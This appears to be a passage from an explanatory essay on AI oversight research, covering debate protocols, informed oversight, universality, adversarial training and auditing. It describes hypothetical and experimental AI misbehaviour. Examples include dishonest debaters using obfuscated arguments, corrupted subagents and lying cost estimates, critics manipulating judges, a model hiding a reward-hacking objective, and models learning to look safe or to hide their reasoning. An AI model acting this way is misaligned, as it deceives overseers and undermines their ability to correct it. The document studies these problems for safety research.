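Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes experiments in which people played these roles. Ought, a non-profit that studied how to delegate open-ended questions, asked judges what a music critic thought of an album but let them read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One answered honestly and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a wrong answer, but neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions, each of which started a new round where a different judge chose between the experts' answers.

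Ought couldn't show that the honest expert won reliably. Participants made avoidable mistakes and didn't develop good ways of questioning the experts as they played. One tree ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and didn't reach a verdict. Ought then introduced a version in which the two experts agree on a single path to explore and stop contesting the rest of the tree.

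A later experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), tested whether judges can assess a finished argument when each judge sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, then supported it with subclaims and quotations. Another expert chose quotations that undermined each step. At least four judges rated every step. If they found any step unlikely to be valid, the whole claim counted as false.

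The analysis covers 2,722 judgements and 49 claims, 24 of them true and 25 false. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the best setting accepted ten of the true claims and one of the false ones. But this setting let a single very sceptical judge cause a claim to be rejected, and Ought chose it after seeing the data. A more ordinary setting accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

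With the best setting, Ought's judges caught 96% of the false claims, more than the 90% that a ten-way tree needs. But they did so only by rejecting more than half of the true claims, which the tree calculation doesn't allow for. The arguments had about four steps each, so a sound step passed roughly 81% of the time if the judgements were independent. At that rate, only 1.6% of true claims would pass if their arguments had 20 steps. This is a good reason to have a critic choose one path instead of requiring every step in the tree to pass.

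In the ordinary setting, the judges accepted nine false claims, eight of them partly because they didn't notice that evidence was missing. For example, one claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. Nothing showed that the politics excited the reviewer, who in fact cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert couldn't explain this because the rules allowed only quotations.

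Another claim described a group of activists as high-school students, and the quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The review made clear that they were immature adults, but the evidence was scattered across the text and wouldn't fit into a 200-character rebuttal. These failures are partly due to Ought's rules. Letting critics write explanations should help, although malicious critics could then use them to mislead.

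### Errors that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, ran debates between people about physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Early on, dishonest debaters won by being evasive or by changing what an ambiguous word meant. Barnes and Christiano countered this with fixed formats and cross-examination. In cross-examination, a debater can question a saved copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know where the argument has gone since. (Human experiments had to use a teammate instead.)

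They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can say which step contains the mistake.

Suppose a dishonest agent claims that RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long, is prime. Mathematicians can prove that it isn't, but nobody knows its factors. The agent divides the possible values of the smallest factor into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. One of these two statements must be false, but a critic who could tell which would have made progress towards factoring the number. After ten rounds of halving in total, the agent has made 1,024 such statements, and only one is false.

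The same trick works outside number theory. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is unclear how well the flaws were hidden.

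Changing the burden of proof doesn't help. If the critic loses whenever it can't find the error, obfuscated arguments win. But if the critic can win by insisting that there is an error somewhere, it will also defeat long honest arguments. Checking individual steps does little to help the judge distinguish the two, because almost every step in an obfuscated argument is correct.

A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this kind. Barnes thought this was the obvious next step, but expected that the honest debater often couldn't justify the suspicion to the judge. For example, an experienced physicist may only have a feeling that an approach will get messy. But Barnes and Christiano thought an honest debater might be able to justify the suspicion for RSA-2048, by explaining that factoring is much harder than testing for primality.

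Theoretical results for debate had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw in a bad argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if many steps are wrong. They doubted that either kind of argument could justify many important decisions.

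Barnes added that amplification has the same problem. A corrupted subagent near the top can split a question into parts that the model doesn't know how to answer, and telling this apart from a good split sometimes requires unpacking the whole tree. The corrupted subagent doesn't need to know where the error is, and the agents below it may all be sound and honestly report that each part is probably fine.

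### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the critic's job. The critic no longer has to find the flaw, but only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. They call the two agents the prover and the estimator. The game works roughly like this:

1. The prover says whether a claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is.
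2. The prover says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The rules work out what these probabilities imply for the original claim. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover predicted, the prover wins the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses it.
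5. The prover chooses a subclaim to open, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
6. At the bottom, a human judges the last claim. The prover wins or loses the gap between that verdict and the estimator's last probability, again depending on whether it predicted the direction correctly.

Suppose a dishonest prover supports a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which one is false. The estimator says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 90% probability of being true, while the whole claim has a probability of zero. If the prover calls one of the 90% figures too low, it wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so it gains nothing on average, and the estimator has defeated the argument without finding the flaw.

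An estimator can say the same about an honest argument. If all ten subclaims are true, the honest prover opens one and wins only 0.1, even though the estimator was wrong about the whole claim by 1. The protocol compensates by multiplying the stakes by a factor ρ each round. Here ρ is 10, so an error of 0.1 in a subclaim counts as much as an error of 1 in the whole claim.

The factor depends on the argument's stability. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's truth value with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. When ten subclaims must all hold, ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with a claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies support it, critics would have to overturn a quarter of those to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

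Their main theorem makes two promises. Let d be the depth of the tree. If a truthful prover knows the answers to all its subclaims and has a ρ-stable way of splitting the claim, its expected reward is at least

1 / ρ^(d+1)

against any estimator, except on a small share of questions. For any prover, honest or not, there is also an estimator that holds its average reward to at most

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

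Here η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. A prover that is right 80% of the time therefore gets at most about 80% of the honest prover's guaranteed reward, which gives it an incentive to become more accurate. The limit on a dishonest prover's reward holds even if its arguments are unstable.

Stable arguments also reduce the number of debates needed for training. In a tree with two ten-way splits, opening paths at random takes about 100 debates to expose one flaw. At ρ = 4, the protocol needs about 16 for a useful training signal, ignoring constant factors. If all ten subclaims have to be true, ρ is 10 and this advantage disappears.

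The protocol also rejects some true claims, because it can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. Mathematical proofs are an example, since one wrong step invalidates the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove the mathematical parts in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and debate the rest.

The estimator's workload is another obstacle. The theorem's bound on the extra computation includes the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. Going from two subclaims to ten makes this factor about 84 million times as large, so the guarantee is practical only for trees with few subclaims per split.

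The theorem also shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof constructs it using the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so developers have to hope that training finds such an estimator. A July 2026 revision corrected the original main theorem, which had defined stability incorrectly.

In a tree with corrupted subagents, the protocol helps mainly by removing the reward for obfuscation during training. The overseer can't tell from a low probability for the whole argument which subagent to remove.

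### Trials with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in a version of prover-estimator debate to argue about the answers to multiple-choice questions on passages several thousand words long. Both agents began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced the human judge. The training didn't produce truthful reasoning. The agents either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that revealed nothing useful.

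Guan and Hou conclude that small scale alone doesn't explain the failure, because gradient-based training may not produce honest behaviour even when the incentives favour honesty in theory. That is plausible, but a test with such a weak model can't show that a stronger one would also fail. Even before training, the estimator sometimes didn't return a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained it to give an accurate probability for each subclaim separately, and separate probabilities can't represent the fact that exactly one of ten subclaims is false. If the estimator rates each at 90% and treats them as independent, the estimated chance that the whole argument is true is still 35%.

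Brown-Cohen and Kenton had more success with a simpler game, in which one agent solves a competition mathematics problem, another criticises the solution and a language model judges. When they trained the solver without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the solver's true accuracy peaked early and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a higher level and stayed there. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy with the judge alone and the best with the correct answers as the training signal.

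The critic learned to manipulate the judge as well. It wrote in capitals and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs that did not limit the length of the critic's visible output. The limit may also have removed some valid criticism.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that lies, because they keep only the solver's first answer after training. Lying critics are a bigger problem in an amplification scheme. If parents rely on the critics' objections to decide which subanswers to use, false objections will make them discard good ones. A scheme that uses the same model for both roles would also train its subagents to mislead their overseers.

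A critic also needs a competent judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for its answer and nobody replies. On tasks in code, logic and mathematics, debate helped only when the judge, a weaker model, was above a certain level of ability. Judges above that level included Claude Opus 4.5, judging Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash, judging Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the early rounds of amplification, the copies may be too weak to judge such disputes, in which case people would have to judge them.

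## Can the overseer inspect the subagents it is built from?

A critic can only point out flaws in what an agent has written, but an overseer could also look inside the agent. Such inspection is attractive in an amplification scheme because every copy of a model runs on the same weights. To find out whether the subagents prefer pleasing answers to true ones, the overseer could examine one model instead of reading 111 answers. But the overseer consists mostly of copies of that model or of an earlier version, so it may share the fault it is looking for.

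### Knowing what the agent knows

Suppose a city wants an original design for a tram stop, and the agent copies one from an obscure catalogue in its training data. The agent may have information about where the design came from, but the overseer would have to compare the design with every published one to detect the copying, and being smarter than the agent wouldn't help much. Christiano used a similar example about original art to introduce informed oversight, which requires the evaluator to have whatever information the evaluated model has about its own output.

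Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an encyclopedia article, states the problem more formally. A strong agent B oversees a weak agent A. A produces an output y that is worth U(y) to B, and B gives A a reward B(y). The reward works as intended if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A. Roughly, this means that A can't use what it knows to predict where the reward will be wrong. The agent that copied the tram stop can predict this, because it knows the copied design will score as original.

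One remedy is to show B how A arrived at its output. As *Informed oversight* points out, B then has to understand something about how A's mind is organised, and a neural network's activations come without labels. Christiano suggests letting the agent share weights with a second model that writes explanations, so that the explanations can draw on what the agent has computed. Sharing weights doesn't ensure that the explanations are honest.

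Wei Dai asked why the overseer couldn't reject any action it doesn't understand. The agent would then be no more capable than its overseer, but the next round of amplification could make up for that. Christiano replied that, as with the patterns that meta-execution can't break down, the overseer would give up actions that work for reasons nobody has discovered. By the time amplification produced an overseer that understood those actions, a stronger agent would have found subtler ones.

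Christiano also doubted that the rule made sense, because every action has some consequences that nobody understands. An overseer could watch a program send bits across a network, see everything it does, and still have no idea whether it is causing trouble.

Wei Dai then proposed that the overseer should judge each action as if it had thought of the action itself. The overseer would sometimes approve a harmful plan, but it would make the same mistake when acting alone. Christiano thought the cases differed because an overseer that works out a sophisticated plan usually knows why the plan works, unless it got lucky or ran a very powerful search. But an agent trained for approval may propose a plan because the overseer can't see the plan's faults.

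### When does an overseer know enough?

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define when an overseer is informed enough. Roughly, an overseer is universal for a computation if the overseer's beliefs already take account of any knowledge we could attribute to the computation.

We find out what the overseer believes by asking it, but Christiano allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to the computation. If a chess program plays as though a pawn were worth three moves, we can say it believes this. If a program returns 1 for 113,327 but would have returned 0 if the number had been composite, we can say it knows the number is prime. A corrupted subagent may therefore have beliefs that it never states.

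To compare the two, let E be our own expectations, E₁ the overseer's and E₂ those we ascribe to the computation. The overseer dominates the computation if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

The overseer dominates a subagent if, whatever we learn about their beliefs, we still expect the overseer's estimate to be right on average. Suppose the overseer expects a tram line to cost €400 million, while a subagent's internal calculations imply €460 million. If learning both figures would move our own estimate to €430 million, the subagent knows something the overseer has missed. If the overseer dominates the subagent, our estimate stays at €400 million, because the overseer has already taken the subagent's reasons into account.

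No single overseer can dominate every possible computation, so Christiano gives each computation C its own overseer, A[C], which should be only slightly more powerful than C. In the practical versions, the overseer can use C as a hint. For example, its agents might read a transcript of C's run, or train together with C and share its weights and activations. *Nuances with ascription universality* treats the idea as a formal version of transparency or honesty.

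A universal overseer would expose a subagent that lies. Suppose the subagent estimates that the bridges cost €60 million but reports €20 million because a low figure gets plans approved. The figure it reports depends on the higher estimate, so we can ascribe that estimate to the subagent. The overseer must therefore already have taken the estimate into account and can penalise the lie. Christiano gives the example of an agent that designs a computer with a hidden backdoor. If the agent has good reason to think the backdoor will work, the overseer knows about it too.

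The same reasoning applies to training. If the agent picks the action with the higher reward, the overseer must think that action is better. We trust the overseer's beliefs over the agent's and our own, so we should also expect that action to be better.

Universality offers less protection against honest errors. If the subagent doesn't know that its figure is wrong, universality doesn't require the overseer to know either. The definition also covers only what we should expect, so a subagent can still trick the overseer by acting on an assumption that the overseer finds silly but that happens to be true. If developers choose among a million subagents, one of them may well be lucky in this way. Christiano therefore requires the overseer to dominate the entire process, including the choice of subagent. Training is itself a selection process, so an overseer that understands only the finished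 model may not be enough.

### The cases Christiano finds hard

In most of Christiano's hard cases, a computation searches for a program that correctly answers a set of old questions, then uses that program to answer new ones. The overseer has to learn whatever the program has learned.

The easiest program to match is one that makes deductions from rules, such as the rule that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. An overseer with access to the old questions can check that the rules explain the answers, then adopt the rules and follow the deductions itself.

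A program that simulates a room atom by atom is harder to inspect. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation may contain a lot of information about them, but only as positions of atoms. The overseer needs what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, which translates facts about atoms into facts about people. He hopes that finding this translation is not much harder than finding the program was.

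His example of alien reasoning is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers according to a mathematical rule. Each row corresponds to some fact about the world, but the rows are not labeled. There may be an argument for why the method works, but it could be much longer than the program and much harder to find. Other successful methods may have no such argument. The overseer would have to use the program's track record to work out what the rows mean and whether to trust them.

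Christiano hopes that the correct reading will stand out because it explains both why the table obeys its rules and why the forecasts come true. He calls this discussion speculative, but the case it covers is the one that matters most for neural networks, whose internal representations nobody designed.

He is more optimistic about a program that designs another program, because an overseer that understands the first should also understand why the first relies on the second. He worries much more about computations that work but are opaque.

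In a later discussion he described a case closer to corruption, in which a process makes true statements to earn trust that it plans to exploit later. Every correct statement strengthens the evidence that the process is reliable, so the overseer can be fooled unless it knows why the process tells the truth.

Universality also depends on who is assessing it. A debate that Alice judges can't be universal from Bob's point of view unless Bob thinks Alice knows everything he does. This conflicts with low-bandwidth oversight, since a tree of people who each read two words at a time won't be universal by ordinary standards.

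Christiano suggests judging such a tree from a similarly limited point of view and then arguing that this is good enough. For example, he thinks we should be fairly happy if someone who knew little chemistry expected an AI system to be safe, although the system could still cause a disaster that any chemist would have predicted. This offers limited reassurance when the fault may lie in a subagent's specialised knowledge.

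One commenter objected that outputs don't determine a system's beliefs, just as an imperfectly rational person's behaviour doesn't determine their preferences. Christiano replied that he doesn't need a single correct way to ascribe beliefs, because the overseer has to match every reasonable one. Arbitrary ascriptions are easy to match because no real work has gone into making those beliefs accurate. This reply avoids the objection but leaves "reasonable" undefined, which he considers the largest informal part of the definition.

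He didn't think any of his practical versions was plausibly universal without further mechanisms. At the end of 2021, his research group published a related problem called "eliciting latent knowledge", which is how to get a model to report what it knows. The group hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either solving the problem or understanding why it is hard.

### Inputs that nobody has tried

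An overseer that can recognise bad answers still needs to find the inputs that cause them. In 2018, Christiano discussed three ways to make models behave acceptably even on their worst inputs. He cared mainly about malign failures, in which the model uses its intelligence to do something harmful, and was willing to tolerate ordinary mistakes. He also assumed that the overseer would be significantly smarter than the model, which amplification is supposed to ensure.

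In adversarial training, a second agent searches for inputs that make the model fail, and the model then trains on them. But some failures will always be too hard to find. In Christiano's illustration, the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, so a year of searching finds about two dozen failures, and a thousand years finds only about ten more. An attacker or a more complicated world may then produce the next one.

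*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tested adversarial training on a filter meant to reject stories in which someone gets hurt. Human adversaries, some using a software tool, looked for injuries the filter would miss. The training roughly doubled the time they needed to find one, but they could still do it in under an hour.

It may be possible to estimate the risk from inputs that nobody can find. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats a team of testers as a random process that produces inputs, and discusses how to estimate the probability that it produces a catastrophic one. This probability could be small but positive even if the team never finds such an input. A good estimate would avoid the 3/n limit on what clean tests can prove, though it would still apply only to the kinds of input that the process produces.

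Verification means searching for a proof that no input makes the model misbehave. A proof would cover both triggered and learned failures, as long as it rules out the harm in question. Current methods work poorly on large models, and someone also has to specify what counts as misbehaviour. Christiano at first thought the need for a specification was nearly fatal, since nobody can write down everything a transit planner shouldn't do. Amplification offers a partial way round this. If developers trust a slow composed system, they can use a model of it as the specification and try to prove that the fast model never does anything the slow system would classify as catastrophic.

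A commenter expected such a proof to require orders of magnitude more queries to the slow system than training does. Christiano thought the overhead could be modest if avoiding catastrophe is easy and the main task is hard. For example, most plans for a tram network don't involve sabotage, so a model may need little of its capacity to avoid it.

The third approach, transparency, targets learned faults. Christiano imagines aliens who simulate human evolution to obtain mathematicians. The humans solve every problem they receive, so tests of their behaviour find nothing wrong. If the aliens could read minds, they might discover that the humans cooperate only out of fear of death and would escape at the first opportunity.

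He is optimistic because training makes a part of a model intelligent only if that part does something during training. A harmful plan that requires intelligence should therefore use machinery that was already running on the training data, and inspectors can look for it there without guessing the trigger. He warned that this argument is subtle and easy to get wrong. The argument also gives little help with a simple fault, such as a learned habit of repeating a harmful phrase, because it needs hardly any intelligence.

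Transparency becomes riskier when developers train on what it reveals. After many rounds, they may have removed the faults they can understand and kept the others. Christiano advised developers who discover a potentially catastrophic fault to treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

Hubinger's agenda nevertheless includes training on the overseer's findings. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes research he did at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance. In the version described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, the model is trained both to imitate the composed system and to lower the probability of catastrophe that the composed system assigns to it. The model can lower that probability by becoming safer or by becoming better at looking safe.

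### A fault assembled in small steps

Wei Dai described how training could corrupt a model even if the model never plans anything. Reinforcement learning might find a line of thought, apparently unrelated to the overseer, that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement. The agent would receive a high reward, so training would strengthen that line of thought. An inspector looking for an intention to deceive would find none. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* similarly argues that the adversary may be a relatively stupid process such as gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights.

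Hubinger called this a real concern and proposed inspecting the history of the model as well as the finished product. Let M₁, M₂ and so on be the versions of the model after each training step, and let Amp(M) be a person working with copies of M. If an attack takes at least r steps to assemble, the procedure is:

1. Start from a version Mᵢ that is free of the attack.
2. At step i + r − 1, before any new attack can be complete, have Amp(Mᵢ) inspect all the versions since Mᵢ.
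3. If it finds an attack under construction, go back to the version just before the attack began and retrain in a way that prevents it.

With r = 100 and i = 500, the composed system built from version 500 would inspect versions 501 to 599 at step 599. This partly solves the problem of a corrupted inspector, because the inspector consists of copies made before the fault.

Wei Dai was puzzled that a larger r should make the problem easier but gives the overseer more versions to inspect. Hubinger replied that the overseer could use binary search, checking the middle version first and then the middle of whichever half contains the change. With 99 versions, finding the last one for which oversight works would take about seven inspections. This assumes that once oversight stops working, it doesn't start working again in a later version.

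The procedure also depends on recognising an unfinished attack. Suppose an attack begins at step 580, and the overseer inspects the model at step 599 and mistakes the attack's first 20 steps for harmless changes. If version 599 becomes the next starting point, a fifth of the attack is already in place. The attack could be complete by step 679, and the corrupted model could then earn high rewards for almost 20 steps before the next inspection at step 698.

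Hubinger himself cautioned that the overseer must not be too exploitable. The procedure fails if training can easily reach a model that convinces the overseer it is acceptable without passing through any version that looks unacceptable. He saw reasons to expect that this could be avoided. An uncertain overseer can ask for a more transparent model, and an informed overseer knows what the model knows, so the model can't exploit secret knowledge. Wei Dai replied that this rules out one class of attack, but a strong argument would have to cover every class.

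They also disagreed about whether training will remain slow and continuous. Hubinger expected that it would, so a composed system built from some earlier version could always oversee the current one. Wei Dai pointed out that people sometimes see where a line of improvement is going and skip to the end, and a better training method might also skip steps. If such a jump completed an attack in a single step, r would be 1 and there would be no intermediate versions to inspect. In the earliest rounds, when the copies are weak, Hubinger would rely more on people with good tools for understanding simple models.

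Hubinger and Wei Dai disagreed partly because they had different kinds of training in mind. Hubinger assumed that the model learns its answers by imitation, and that oversight only has to check whether the model is transparent. Wei Dai was thinking of the plan to use reinforcement learning for the answers too, in which case the model could learn to exploit any flaw in the overseer's judgement. Hubinger mostly agreed and said he was more sceptical than Christiano about moving away from imitation. When asked what looking for attacks would involve, he called it "the hard part" and a very open question.

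His *Overview of 11 proposals* gives further reasons for caution. The model learns to imitate systems no stronger than the overseer, but it could become stronger than those systems if it finds a more compact way to do what they do. Without such compression, the method would need too much compute. Even an overseer stronger than the model could miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it, and a deceptive model may try to make its reasoning harder to read. Inspections therefore have to be frequent enough to catch deception when it first appears.

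Hubinger suggests checking for a simpler property that would rule out deception, such as myopia. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH's answer, and ignores the answer's consequences. A model that deceives its overseer to gain something later is therefore not myopic. Verifying myopia may be easier than finding a particular lie, but it also requires tools for identifying the standard a model uses. If training doesn't produce models transparent enough for this check, they may never pass it, and the scheme would become too resource-intensive to use.

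### What can auditors find?

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested human inspectors in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models that score its answers, and to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

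This is good evidence that access to more than a model's answers helps, and that people can find a learned fault without knowing in advance what to look for. But the training data included documents describing the flaws, which gave the teams clues. In an amplification scheme, the data might contain no such clues. An auditor would have learned very little from the number sequences that passed on a preference for owls. The auditors were also people, not copies of the model.

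Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read this reasoning more easily than the model's weights. Developers acknowledge that it doesn't fully show what a model is doing. The reasoning could become less useful if training rewards reasoning that looks good, because the model may learn to leave out whatever the overseer dislikes.

This concern arose at OpenAI, where graders accidentally scored models' written reasoning during some of the reinforcement learning for recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence that this did not make the reasoning harder to monitor, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. That is reassuring about accidental grading in part of training, but relaxed adversarial training would apply such pressure deliberately and throughout,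 to a model whose copies will help build the next overseer.
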